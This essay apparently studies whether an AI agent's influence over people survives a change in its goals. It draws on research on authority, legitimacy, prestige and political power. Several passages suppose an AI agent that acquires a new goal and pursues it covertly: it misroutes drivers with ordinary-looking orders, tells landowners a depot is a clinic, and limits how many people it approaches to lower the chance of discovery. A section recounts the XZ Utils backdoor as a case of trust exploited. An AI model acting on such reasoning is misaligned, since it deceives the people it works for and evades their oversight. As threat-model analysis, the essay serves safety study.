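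Within those limits, people often obey without much thought. Chester Barnard, who had been president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, described this in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He imagined ranking all the orders someone might receive by how acceptable they are. Some are clearly unacceptable, some are borderline, and some lie in the person's "zone of indifference", which means the person obeys them without questioning the authority behind them. For example, a soldier who joins an army that moves its men around a region does not much care which town he is sent to.

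Barnard thought the zone of orders people accept without question covers roughly what they expected when they joined the organisation. The more the benefits of belonging outweigh the burdens, the wider the zone. He also thought people accept an order only if they understand it, can carry it out, and believe it is compatible with their own interests and the organisation's purpose.

The last condition ties authority to a goal, but only through what people believe about the order. Suppose the scheduling agent acquires a new goal of keeping one customer short of stock. It can send the drivers elsewhere with orders that look just like its old ones. The drivers would refuse if they knew the reason, but they will probably go without asking, because people seldom ask the reason for an order in their zone of indifference. The agent's authority would help much less if its new goal were to win an election,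 because it can't use routine delivery orders to tell drivers how to vote. The same authority may therefore serve a new goal well when that goal requires only familiar actions, but hardly at all otherwise.

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon adopted Barnard's idea and called the zone the "area of acceptance". In his 1946 article *The Proverbs of Administration*, he says that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets someone else's decision guide his behaviour, whatever his own view of its merits. Outside that area, the subordinate considers the merits and may refuse. If he agrees because the reasons are good, his superior has persuaded him, and a colleague of equal rank might have done so with the same arguments.

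### How much legitimacy changes what people do

For his book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed people in Chicago about the police, the courts and their own compliance with the law. He interviewed 1,575 people by telephone and 804 of them again a year later, according to the summary by the US Department of Justice's Office of Justice Programs (1990). People were more likely to comply when they felt that legal authorities were legitimate.

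In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support for Policing* (2003), Sunshine and Tyler tested a broader version of this idea in New York City. In 2001 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of registered voters and analysed 483 of the replies. In 2002, after the attack on the World Trade Center, they ran a telephone survey and analysed about 1,400 interviews. Both surveys asked people whether they obeyed the law, would help the police, and would let the police use more discretion.

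The table shows how strongly legitimacy is linked to each of these. A value of 0.22 means that if two people are alike in the other respects measured but differ by one standard deviation in how legitimate they think the police are, their compliance differs by 0.22 standard deviations on average.

| | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the law | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Helping the police | 0.30 | 0.26 |
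| Giving the police more discretion | 0.40 | 0.35 |

Legitimacy predicted compliance better than fear of being caught. The values for fear were 0.18 in 2001 and 0.06 in 2002. But both effects were small. All the factors together, including age, sex and education, accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in compliance in 2001 and 8 percent in 2002. People also reported their own compliance, and only 22 percent of those who received the 2001 questionnaire returned it.

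Each New York survey measured everything at one time, so it could not show whether people's views of the police or their obedience to the law came first. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledge that people who already obey the law may come to see the police as legitimate. The Chicago study is stronger on this point because it could compare changes in people's attitudes over the year with changes in their behaviour.

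In the table, legitimacy also appears to have more effect on some requests than on others. People who thought the police legitimate were noticeably more willing to grant them discretion, but only slightly more likely to obey the law themselves. This may partly reflect how the surveys worked. Someone who has just said that the police deserve respect will probably also say that they deserve discretion, and saying so requires no sacrifice.

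In both surveys, the best predictor of legitimacy was whether people thought the police used fair procedures, ahead of whether they thought the police were good at fighting crime. This is one of the better reasons to think that authority could survive a change of aim. People who accept an authority because it hears their side and treats them with respect might keep accepting it when it pursues something new, as long as it still treats them well. The surveys didn't test this, since the police had the same job throughout. Threats would probably not help. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that regulating people by threats can undermine their own commitment to rules and authorities.

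People's morals also limit authority. *Obeying the Law in America* reports that both legitimacy and morality influenced compliance in Tyler's 1990 study. Both usually favor obeying the law against murder, but many people see nothing wrong with copying software. Tyler's 1990 book gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which some Americans fought because they thought the government legitimate, whether or not they thought the war wise, while others resisted partly because they thought the war immoral. The same government order was therefore within the area of acceptance for some people but not for others.

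### Which kinds of power reach furthest

In *The Bases of Social Power* (1959), the social psychologists John French and Bertram Raven distinguished five bases of power and considered the scope of each.

| Base | Why people comply | Expected range |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | They hope for a benefit | Whatever the holder can reward |
| Coercion | They fear a penalty | Whatever the holder can punish |
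| Legitimacy | They think the holder has a right to direct them | Usually what the office or custom allows |
| Reference | They identify with the holder, or want to | Generally the widest |
| Expertise | They think the holder knows more | The holder's own subjects |

French and Raven expected the range of each base of power to vary a good deal from case to case. They thought referent power would generally have the widest range because people who identify with someone may copy that person's clothes, opinions and politics. Expert power is narrower because people credit experts with knowledge of particular subjects. They allowed for some halo effect, but also mentioned eminent physicists who had found that their standing in physics did not extend to international politics. The office that confers legitimate power usually sets its limits, although in some cultures the old may direct the young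 in almost everything.

They also proposed that using power outside its range tends to reduce it, for reasons that differ from one base to another. People lose confidence in experts who speak confidently outside their subject. When a manager gives orders beyond his office, his subordinates see him as having less right to give orders and are less drawn to him. Someone who offers a reward for an impossible task makes later promises less believable. If this is right, the medical adviser takes a risk whenever it mentions shipping, because a failed attempt could reduce the influence it already has.

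French and Raven offered these claims as hypotheses, and they did not say how much power someone would lose by a failed attempt. Still, the hypotheses suggest that an agent that expects its goals to change would do better to inspire devotion than to build a reputation for expertise. The medical adviser has mostly expert power, so a popular singer with as many admirers might find it easier to interest them in shipping.

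Another drawback of rewards and punishments is that, unlike the other bases of power, they work only while the holder can see whether people comply. In 1965 Raven added a sixth base, information, which works by giving people facts or arguments that change their minds. Once convinced, people no longer need to think about who convinced them. An agent that persuades people this way may get lasting results, but it has little control over what those people do afterwards. If its goal changes, they may keep acting on arguments that no longer suit it.

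### Earning permission to deviate

An agent with a new aim may need people to tolerate behaviour they did not expect. Hollander (1958), in *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, offers a theory of how much they will tolerate. He began with the puzzle that group leaders seem to follow their group's norms more faithfully than anyone, yet are best able to change them.

Hollander argues that group members can conform first and deviate later. A new member who meets the group's expectations and is good at its tasks makes a favourable impression, which Hollander calls "idiosyncrasy credit". The member can later spend this credit by behaving in ways the group would not accept from others. Popularity and status outside the group also add to the balance. Poor performance and deviant behaviour reduce it, and serious or frequent deviations reduce it faster. If the balance reaches zero, the group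 stops seeing the person as a member and may push them out.

Hollander suggests that a high-status member of a group loses less credit than a marginal one for the same act. In his example, growing a beard in a 1950s fraternity could be disastrous for one student and hardly matter for another.

This theory supports the idea of influence as a general-purpose resource more than most of those above. Members earn credit by being good at one thing and can use it for something unrelated. A chess club might tolerate odd clothes or unusual politics from a skilled player. Likewise, people might show the medical adviser some patience when it first brings up shipping, because it has given them good advice for years.

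Hollander set several limits on this. People have a separate balance in each group they belong to, so the chess player's credit may be worth nothing at work. Leaders have more freedom than other members to depart from the rules that apply to everyone, but not from the duties of their own role. A leader whom the group expects to innovate can lose status by playing safe. Members must also believe that the leader sincerely wants to belong. An adviser that neglected medicine for shipping would be failing in its own role and giving patients reason to doubt that it cared about them. Credit mainly brings tolerance. Hollander points out that people with plenty of credit need not become leaders, and patients might forgive the adviser's new interest without helping with it.

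Hollander tested part of the theory in an experiment published in 1960. Groups of students made a series of decisions with a man who was secretly working for the experimenter and was usually right. In some groups he broke the agreed procedures early, and in others he followed them at first. The groups accepted more of his suggestions as they saw him succeed, and more if he had conformed before he deviated. Wahrman and Pugh ran a modified version in 1972 and found instead that a competent member gained more influence by breaking the rules early. This may be because people take early rule-breaking by someone who is usually right as a sign of confidence. If so, an agent that plans to deviate later may gain less by conforming first than Hollander's theory predicts.

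## How much influence survives a change of aim?

According to Hollander's theory, people tolerate some unexpected behaviour from someone who has served them well. This suggests that an agent could keep some of its influence when its aim changes, but we can't tell from the theory how much. Economists have a way to measure the loss when a firm builds equipment for one job and then wants to use it for another, and the same method works for influence.

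### Measuring transfer

The economist Oliver Williamson wrote about "asset specificity", meaning how closely an asset fits one use. Snyder (2024), in *Asset Specificity*, measures it by the value an asset loses when its owner moves it to its next best use. He gives the example of the iPhone's own type of plug, which didn't fit Android phones. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, describes how Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity to make car bodies for General Motors in 1919. If General Motors had stopped buying, Fisher could not have switched that capacity to other car makers immediately or without cost.

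Influence can lose value in the same way. We can measure its value for an aim much as Dahl measured power, as the difference between two probabilities:

value for an aim = chance of success with the influence − chance of success without it

Transfer is then a ratio:

transfer = value for the new aim ÷ value for the old aim

Suppose an agent's followers raise its chance of reaching its old aim from 10 to 60 percent, but its chance of reaching its new aim only from 10 to 20 percent. Their value falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the transfer, which is the new value divided by the old, is 0.2. A transfer of 1 means the followers are as useful as before. The transfer is above 1 if they help more with the new aim than they did with the old one, and negative if they make the agent less likely to reach the new aim.

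This differs from Snyder's measure in one respect. A firm that loses its customer can look for the next best use of its machines, but an agent whose final goal has changed can't choose a new goal to suit its followers. The medical adviser from the earlier sections could probably sell its patients vitamins with hardly any loss of influence, but that doesn't help if it now wants a shipping company.

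The economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward called an asset "plastic" if its user can choose among a wide range of legitimate uses (Klein 2007, *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*). Influence would be a goal-neutral resource only if it were plastic in this sense and also kept most of its value across all those uses.

Transfer can be low even if every follower stays loyal. Most of the adviser's patients own no shares, so their loyalty helps little in a bid for a company. Transfer can also be low for money. A million dollars may pay for a vaccination campaign, but it won't buy control of a company that costs fifty million. A fair comparison between influence and money therefore needs a new aim about as demanding as the old one.

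### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent wants a clinic built on land that belongs to ten people, and the plan goes ahead if six of them sign. All ten sign. Four sign because the agent pays them, three because they trust its medical expertise and it tells them the town needs a clinic, and three because they want better health care as much as it does.

Then the agent's goal changes to getting a shipping depot on the same land, which again requires six signatures. The four people it pays will sign for the same fee, assuming they don't object to a depot more than they did to a clinic. The three who trusted its medical expertise have no reason to think it understands shipping, and the three who wanted a clinic don't want a depot. The plan fails because the agent has only four signatures.

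The agent has kept 40 percent of its supporters, but the transfer is zero, because the original group made the clinic certain and the remaining supporters are too few to get the depot built. The transfer is lower than the share of supporters kept because a project needs six signatures, and having five is no better than having none. The same threshold can also make the transfer higher than that share. If the agent had been paying six of the ten, it would have lost four supporters and still had enough to get the depot built, for a transfer of 1.

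The supporters who stayed after the agent's aim changed were the ones it had paid. They stayed only because the agent still had its money, so we can learn little from them about influence that rests on anything else.

The result also depends heavily on the three people who trusted the agent's expertise, since it needs only two of them to sign. Suppose they might sign for the depot after all, out of general respect for the agent. If each signs with probability *p* and they decide independently, the chance that at least two sign is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If they discuss it and all make the same choice, the chance is *p*. Since success with the clinic was certain, the transfer equals the chance of success with the depot in each case.

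| Chance that each one signs | Transfer if they decide separately | Transfer if they all do the same |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

So it matters a great deal how readily people who trust an expert on one subject will follow the same expert on another.

The landowners in this example know about the depot. We can call the influence that survives open transfer when supporters know the new aim, and hidden transfer when they don't. If the agent told the landowners that the papers were still for a clinic, all ten would sign and it would get its depot through hidden transfer. Most of the research concerns open transfer.

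### Standing that spreads to other tasks

People who know nothing about depots still have to decide whose opinion to follow, and they may turn to someone they already respect. From the 1960s onward, the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed status characteristics theory to explain puzzling earlier findings of this kind. In American bomber crews, pilots had more influence than gunners over the group's answer to a problem, even when the problem had nothing to do with flying. In mock juries, people with higher-ranking jobs talked more and had more influence, although their jobs were seldom relevant to the case.

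A status characteristic is a difference between people that others rank and connect with competence. Berger's group called it specific if it concerns a definite ability, such as skill at arithmetic, and diffuse if it also carries a vague expectation of general competence, as education, occupation, sex and race often do. Their central claim is that once people notice such a difference, they act as though it is relevant to the task unless something shows them that it isn't. The bomber crews could therefore treat a pilot's status as relevant to puzzles without believing that pilots are better at them, because nobody had given them a reason to think it was irrelevant.

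In the standard experiment, two people who cannot see each other judge which of two colours covers more of a pattern. The colours cover almost equal areas, so there is no real answer. Each person makes a first choice, sees what is supposedly the partner's choice, and then makes a final one. The experimenter arranges for them to usually seem to disagree and counts how often each person gives way. In one version from the 1960s, junior-college students believed that their partner was either at Stanford University or still in high school. Those with the Stanford partner gave way more often, even when nobody had told them that education was relevant to the task.

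If people treat the medical adviser this way, its standing will carry over to shipping by default, and its critics will have to show that medical knowledge is irrelevant there. That would be better for the agent than what French and Raven expected, which is that experts have influence only in their own subjects. But Berger and his colleagues' theory doesn't predict that all of its standing will carry over. It says that people combine everything they know about one another and give more weight to what bears directly on the task. A landowner who had once run a freight company would probably have more influence there than the adviser.

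The theory also applies only to people who are working on a shared task and want to get it right. A landowner deciding what to do with her own field might not fit that description. In the standard experiment, people had almost nothing to go on except their partner's status. The experiment therefore shows that standing can spread when people have no better information, but not how well it would compete with better information if they had it.

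### From fame to votes

Elections provide evidence from outside the laboratory, on a much larger scale. In May 2007 the talk-show host Oprah Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination, the first time she had endorsed a candidate. Her influence over what people bought was well known. Shops sold about 12,000 copies of *Anna Karenina* in the twelve weeks before her book club chose it, and about 643,000 in the twelve weeks after.

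Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, tested whether this influence extended to votes. They couldn't see how individual fans voted, so they compared 2,610 counties, using sales of Winfrey's magazine in 2005, before anyone connected her with Obama, as a measure of how many fans lived in each. After allowing for differences in race, age, sex, income, education and many other things, they found that in states that held primary elections, Obama's share of the vote was about 0.34 percentage points higher in counties where the magazine sold 10 percent more copies per person.

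Over the whole contest, this adds up to 1,015,559 extra votes, which would be enough to account for his lead over Hillary Clinton in the states they studied. The magazine had an estimated 16 million readers per issue, so that is roughly one vote for every sixteen readers. (This is only a guide to the scale, since many readers could not vote in a Democratic primary and many of Winfrey's viewers did not read her magazine.)

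Garthwaite and Moore looked for signs that counties with many Winfrey fans would have liked Obama anyway, and found none. Sales of Winfrey's magazine didn't predict Democratic votes in earlier Senate elections or how liberal a district's representative was. Sales of *People* and *Self*, which have similar readers, didn't predict support for Obama either, and *Self* readers seemed to lean away from him. The number of donations to his campaign also rose more after the endorsement in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well.

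One of their checks is weaker than it looks. They found no link between the magazine and Obama's votes in the 2004 Illinois Senate primary, three years before the endorsement. But Illinois has only 102 counties, and they found no statistically significant link there in 2008 either, when the endorsement should have had an effect. The 2004 result is therefore weak evidence that no link existed before the endorsement.

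The size of the effect is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in CBS News' *A Million Votes For Obama*, put it at about 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.34, and Moore put less weight on the exact number of votes when he spoke to CBS News. The method measures only the net effect, so it can't separate the people who followed Winfrey from any who voted against Obama because of her. Endorsements can lose votes as well as win them. In a Pennsylvania field experiment that Garthwaite and Moore describe, telling Republicans that a liberal group had endorsed two candidates made them less likely to vote for those candidates.

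Winfrey may also be exceptional. Garthwaite and Moore chose her partly because they thought her endorsement was more likely than any other celebrity's to have a measurable effect. According to KQED, a 2010 report from North Carolina State University found that endorsements by George Clooney and Angelina Jolie did not help candidates.

Donald Trump used his fame to win votes for himself. He had hosted the reality show *The Apprentice* for eleven years before he ran for president, according to Political Science Now's *How Entertainment Media Shapes Electoral Behavior*. In *The American Viewer* (2024), Kim and Patterson argue that the show gave him "parasocial" ties with voters, the one-sided bonds that viewers can feel with someone on a screen.

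To test whether those ties won votes, Kim and Patterson needed a reason people watched the show that was unrelated to liking Trump. They used viewers' habit of leaving the television on the same channel. Counties that already watched more NBC, the show's channel, therefore saw more of Trump. Exposure to the show increased his share of the vote in the 2016 Republican primary. This method works only if a county's viewing habits affected its support for Trump through the show alone, which is hard to prove. *How Entertainment Media Shapes Electoral Behavior* reports that Kim and Patterson found no evidence of a similar effect in the general election, which suggests that party loyalty mattered much more there.

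*The Republic of the Inattentive* (2021) reports a national survey from just before the 2016 election that gives some idea of what carried over. Trump supporters who had never watched the show mostly explained their choice by issues such as trade and immigration, while avid fans talked about his character and business expertise. These answers don't prove that the show changed anyone's mind, because people who admire businessmen may be more likely to watch it. But they suggest that fans saw running a business and running a country as related, so that for them the new use of his influence was close to the old one.

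Both positive results come from primaries. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose between them, and an endorsement from someone they trust may count for more. Following the endorsement also took little effort, because anyone who was going to vote anyway only had to pick a different name. An agent whose new aim requires people to act against a strong loyalty, or to make a real sacrifice, should expect less influence than Winfrey or Trump had.

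### Copying people who know about something else

*Trusting the experts* (Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan, 2021) reports an experiment on what people do when they can choose between an expert on the matter and an expert on something else, which elections can't show. The experiment was meant to settle a question about prestige, the respect that people freely give to someone who is good at something. An influential account by Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White had suggested both that prestige can be limited to one field and that prestigious people have influence well beyond their own field.

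Brand and her colleagues recruited 397 people online, in groups of about ten, to answer 100 quiz questions on geography, art history, identifying languages and estimating weights. Players had fifteen seconds to answer each question themselves or copy another player. In the first 60 questions, anyone who chose to copy saw how well the others had scored on that subject. Those who copied nearly always chose the highest scorer. Each player's prestige was the actual number of times others had copied them.

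In the last 40 questions the scores disappeared, and players who wanted to copy had to choose between two kinds of information. The table lists the four pairs. The third column gives the share of copying decisions in which players chose the information they preferred, calculated from the statistical model's estimates. The fourth gives how often they copied anyone.

| Choice on offer | Players preferred | How often | Copying rate |
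|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige in this subject, or in a different one | This subject | 95% | 18% |
| Prestige in all subjects together, or in a different one | All subjects | 92% | 14% |
| Prestige in this subject, or in all together | This subject | 94% | 20% |
| Prestige in a different subject, or a random number | A different subject | 89% | 7% |

Players hardly ever chose prestige from another subject when they could have something better. They did use this prestige when the only alternative was a random number, but they copied on only 7 percent of questions, compared with 18 percent when they could see prestige in the right subject. If we treat copying as a rough measure of influence, that gives a transfer of about 0.4.

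I would not apply that figure to other settings, because the experiment's design doesn't support it. The researchers ran the fourth condition separately, after seeing the results of the others. They also labelled the subjects clearly, so everyone knew when a player's prestige came from a different subject. Some transfer was sensible, because players who did well in one subject tended to do fairly well in the others. Scores correlated at 0.29 to 0.55 between subjects, compared with 0.47 to 0.71 within a subject. An expert whose field has nothing in common with the new one might do worse. The players whom others copied also wanted nothing from anyone, so nobody had to wonder about their motives.

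Brand and her colleagues think people rely more on prestige from distant fields when they don't know a subject well enough to tell who is an expert in it. Someone unfamiliar with science might ask a biologist about physics, while another scientist would look for a physicist. If so, the medical adviser would lose most of its influence over the shareholders who know the shipping business, and those shareholders may own the most shares.

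Other studies suggest the same. In an experiment described by Brand and her colleagues, children of three and four saw bystanders pay attention to one adult and ignore another. If the adults were using objects at the time, the children copied the first adult's choice of object but not of food. In *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups*, members of volunteer groups in Cornwall, such as chess and kayaking clubs, took a quiz alone and as a group, then rated one another's prestige. The ratings were unrelated to how well people did in the quiz, but people who held a position such as captain or secretary tended to be rated higher. General standing in these groups seems to be tied more to holding office than to any particular skill.

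Later research has not repeated the comparison of subjects in a way that would settle how far the finding holds. The 2024 review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* restates the finding but cites only one source for it. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* tests a related question, whether prestige tracks skill at all. In its experiment it usually did, but when participants had very little information about who was succeeding, several people with low skill gained considerable prestige.

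Some experiments find that prestige matters less than the theory assumes. Jiménez and Mesoudi found that people were no more likely to pass on a new and controversial argument if it came from someone prestigious. In *How does prestige bias affect information recall during a pandemic?*, people remembered facts about COVID-19 no better when the source seemed to be a digital influencer than when it seemed to be a doctor or politician. This could also count as evidence for the power of prestige, because the influencer did as well as the doctor on a medical subject. However, people may remember what someone said without acting on it.

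Shared politics can also lead people to overrate an expert's credentials. UC Irvine reports a study in which participants who trusted an expert because of shared politics then judged the expert's training more relevant and experience more extensive than the facts justified. This could help an agent whose new aim still appeals to its allies. The three landowners who wanted a clinic might have supported the agent in building a hospital and overrated its knowledge of construction, but they have no such reason to overrate its knowledge of depots.

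### A backdoor in XZ Utils

Hidden transfer is harder to study in a laboratory, but one case is well documented. XZ Utils is a free data compression program included in nearly every version of the Linux operating system. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it in his spare time. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. During 2022 other accounts with almost no history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to accept help. He replied that it was an unpaid hobby and that he had been struggling with his mental health. By 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new releases.

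In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two releases that contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the remote-login program. Most of the malicious code was in files that looked like ordinary test data. The script that activated it appeared only in the download packages, not in the public copy of the code where other developers would normally look.

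Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, soon included the new releases. Before the releases reached the stable versions that most servers run, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on his machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Within days, the distributions went back to older releases of XZ Utils and Jia Tan lost all access to the project.

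The trust Jia Tan had earned through good maintenance work was just as useful for breaking into computers. There seem to be two reasons. Collin and the other developers didn't know about the new aim, so they had no reason to reconsider their trust. They had also already granted the access. Jia Tan only had to publish another release, which was part of the job, and didn't have to ask anyone to help with a backdoor. The delivery drivers who obey routine orders without asking why are in a similar position.

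We don't know that any aim changed. Whoever was behind the account may have planned the backdoor from the start and done two years of useful work to gain access. The case still shows that the trust did not depend on the real aim, because Collin would have given the same access to an honest contributor who had done the same work. An agent that had been honest for two years and then acquired a hostile goal would have had the same powers.

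Jia Tan's existing access wasn't quite enough, because the backdoor was useless until the distributions included the new release, and Jia Tan had no authority over them. The account therefore encouraged Fedora's developers to adopt the release and praised its new features. This required new persuasion under a false pretext, which worked partly because it is ordinary for a maintainer to ask others to use a program's latest version.

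Hidden transfer lasts only until someone finds out. In the landowner example, the agent that pretends the depot is a clinic gets all ten signatures and a transfer of 1. If the landowners discover the truth before the papers are final, only the four it pays will stay, and the transfer falls to zero. If the probability of discovery is *d*, the expected transfer is 1 − *d*. The agent may also lose influence that the open approach would have preserved, since people who doubt its honesty can stop trusting it on medicine too.

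The probability of discovery grows with the number of people who might notice. Suppose each landowner has a 5 percent chance of finding out, independently of the others, and would tell everyone. With ten landowners, the chance that nobody finds out is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the agent approaches only the six it needs, the chance rises to about 74 percent, and if one signature were enough, it would be 95 percent. A large following therefore protects the agent when supporters know the aim and some may leave, but becomes a risk when the agent has to deceive them all. Jia Tan needed the trust of one tired maintainer to get control of the releases, and Freund, who noticed the delay, had no part in the project.

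## Can influence be stored and exchanged like money?

An agent whose followers are useless for its new goal might still be able to trade their support for something useful. A farmer who has wheat and wants a boat can sell the wheat and buy the boat with the money, without having to find a boatbuilder who wants wheat. If influence could be traded as easily, the medical adviser could exchange its influence over patients for influence over shareholders with little loss, and it would matter much less that its patients own no shares.

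### A means that suits any end

The German sociologist Georg Simmel explained why money can do this in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). Most tools suit some purposes better than others because of their design. Simmel thought money was the purest example of a tool because it has no purpose of its own and isn't tied to any of the purposes it serves. He concluded that a sum of money is worth slightly more than any single thing it can buy, because its owner could choose any of the others instead. A merchant with a stock of wool has to find people who want wool, while a buyer with cash can wait and compare goods.

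Simmel also noticed that in many societies, people from groups kept out of public office, including Huguenots in France and Quakers in England, often went into trade and finance. Money gave them influence that their neighbours would not grant them personally. Unlike money, personal standing depends on who has it and who is asked to respect it.

In practice, people treat money as less interchangeable than Simmel's account suggests. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer showed in *The Social Meaning of Money* (1994) that families set some money aside for particular uses and feel uneasy spending it on anything else. But these limits come mostly from the owner, and a shopkeeper will accept money set aside for rent as readily as any other.

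### Parsons's currency of power

In 1963 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons proposed that political power is a means that leaders hold and that "circulates much like money". Citizens could trade their support for one decision at a time, which Parsons compared to barter. In a complex society, he argued, they instead give leaders general support, which leaders use to make binding decisions on many matters. *The Concept of Influence*, another of his articles from that year, treats influence as a separate medium of the same type that works by persuasion. People accept an influential person's word without asking for the particular facts behind it, much as they accept a banknote although the paper is useless to them.

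The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who worked with Parsons on the idea, called power "the currency of politics". If they are right, an agent with general support could use that support for a new goal without winning anyone over again. Elected office works a little like this, because a president who changes her mind about a policy usually keeps her powers until the next election.

In *Money and Power* (1971), Baldwin objected that Parsons had confused a resource with a relation. Money is a resource that gives its owner purchasing power, the ability to get someone to sell. Power in Dahl's sense should therefore be compared with purchasing power. Purchasing power also has a scope and a domain, although they are so wide that people forget about them. A private citizen can't buy nerve gas or certain kinds of friendship, and an American quarter won't work in a French vending machine.

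Baldwin also thought that the exchange Parsons described was still barter. If one trader swaps a truckload of assorted fruit for a boatload of other goods, the exchange is large and vague, but neither side has received money. Voters who give a party general support in return for general government make a similar swap. For support to work like money, the party would have to accept it to pass it on to someone else.

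### No common price

Baldwin's main argument against treating power like money is that power is so hard to measure that it lacks the standard of value on which money depends. He imagines an economy that has 500,000 kinds of goods and services but no money. Each one has 499,999 prices, one in terms of each of the others, which makes about 125 billion exchange rates. The obvious remedy is to price everything in terms of one good, such as gold or rice. Traders need such a standard before they can use anything as a general medium of exchange, because they have to know what it is worth to other people. Parsons and Deutsch both admit that power is harder to measure than money, but Deutsch plays this down, and Parsons keeps the comparison despite calling it a "crucial difference".

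Political resources are hard to compare with one another. Soldiers, votes and official badges are as easy to count as dollars or pigs, as Baldwin points out, but nobody has agreed how many votes a soldier is worth. Guzzini describes a similar argument by the French political theorist Raymond Aron. Economists can treat a person's many competing wants as one quantity because money lets people compare them on one scale. Politics has no such scale, so Aron denied that states pursue power in the way that firms pursue profit.

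Some scholars replied to Aron that power differs from money only in degree, because diplomats have repeatedly agreed on who is stronger. Guzzini answers that any such agreement is a convention that lasts only while the parties accept it. Money is also a convention of this kind, as people discover when a currency collapses. But millions of strangers accept the same dollar every day, while diplomats may have to argue again at the next conference over what counts as power.

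If politics lacks its own money only because the necessary convention is missing, it might one day acquire one. The sociologist James Coleman considered this possibility in *Political Money* (1970), asking which differences between power and money are intrinsic and which are accidental. In *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, Chazel (1964) had argued that at least one difference is intrinsic, because power creates a hierarchy between people and money does not.

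Baldwin doubted that a political equivalent of money would be desirable. In a totalitarian state, membership of the ruling party may work almost like money, since it lets a person give orders at home, in shops and on the street. In a constitutional state, a police officer's badge works only for certain purposes. Baldwin suspected that such restrictions help keep government limited. If so, authority is hard to convert partly because people deliberately made it that way. An agent that tried to use an official position for an unrelated aim would run into rules written to prevent that.

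Badges and other symbols of legitimate power, such as titles, uniforms and votes, are nevertheless the closest thing to political money that Baldwin could find. An impostor in a police uniform can direct traffic for a while, just as a thief can spend a stolen banknote. Jia Tan's permission to publish new releases of XZ Utils similarly worked for whoever controlled the account. These symbols can also lose value through inflation. If everyone wore a police uniform, drivers would soon stop obeying people who wore one.

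In his 1979 article, Baldwin suggested ranking resources by how well they work on most people, in most matters and in most situations. He expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to rank near the top, and hula hoops near the bottom. But he insisted that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money is in the marketplace. For example, the owner of an oil field can easily trade it for a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily use that ability to gain leadership of the Third World.

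A reputation for keeping promises is the only item near the top of Baldwin's list that consists of other people's beliefs about the agent. Hawley's account of trust suggests why it might belong there, since an agent that people expect to keep its commitments can make new ones. But Baldwin based the ranking on his own expectations and thought others would disagree with parts of it.

### Saving and lending support

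People also use money to save. Economists think people hold cash partly for daily expenses, partly to be ready for a good opportunity, and partly as a precaution against the unexpected. Baldwin suggested looking for political versions of these motives. The precautionary motive matters most for an agent that doesn't know what it will want later, because it has good reason to keep its resources in a form it can use for anything.

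Parsons thought leaders could store support and also promise more of it than they could deliver at once. He compared them to bankers, who lend out most of what customers deposit because the customers seldom all want their money back at the same time. For example, a party leader might promise her party's help to three campaigns and collect a favour for each, although the party couldn't help all three in the same month.

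Baldwin liked this comparison but thought other writers had got the banking wrong. Suppose customers deposit $10 million and banks must keep 20 percent of every deposit. The first bank can lend $8 million. If the borrowers' money ends up in a bank again, that bank can lend $6.4 million, and so on. Total new loans approach

$10 million × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = $40 million

and total deposits approach $50 million. No bank has lent more than people deposited with it. The total grows only because people keep putting the money back. In the same way, the party leader's influence grows only if the campaigns she helps become supporters of the party in turn. If they take the help and leave, she has simply spent it.

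Parsons wanted to show that one person's gain in power need not be another's loss. Baldwin agreed, but said that Dahl's definition had never implied otherwise. For example, if Robinson Crusoe handcuffs himself to Friday, each of them gains power over where the other goes.

Stored influence could also disappear in something like a bank run. A sound bank can fail if its customers panic, because it can't repay everyone at once. An agent that has promised the same followers' help to several allies would be in a similar position if all the allies asked for it in the same week. Promises of political support also have no equivalent of the deposit insurance that many countries use to prevent bank panics.

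### Does military force carry over to other matters?

Parsons and Deutsch extended their comparison to physical force, which they thought backed power as gold had once backed paper money. Baldwin replied that gold has no fixed value or role either. When he was writing, Americans could not legally pay a debt with it. In *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968), the sociologist Anthony Giddens complained more broadly that Parsons set aside most of the questions raised by people who see power as coercion.

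Baldwin returned to the subject in the 1990s in an exchange with Robert Art, another scholar of international relations. In *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996), Art argued that military power helps states with many matters unrelated to war. Baldwin replied in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same journal issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

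Art did not claim that force is as fungible as money, but he thought force affects other matters in two ways. One is spillover, where the security an army provides makes other things possible. After the Second World War, for instance, American protection made it easier for Western European countries to open their markets to one another, because they had less reason to fear that a neighbour would grow rich and then attack. The other is linkage, where a state offers protection, or threatens to withdraw it, to get something unrelated.

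Dealings between the United States and West Germany in the 1960s show how linkage can work. American officials made it clear that keeping their troops in Germany depended on German help with the cost and with the dollar. In 1967, partly because of this pressure, the head of the West German central bank promised in writing that the bank would keep its dollars rather than exchange them for American gold.

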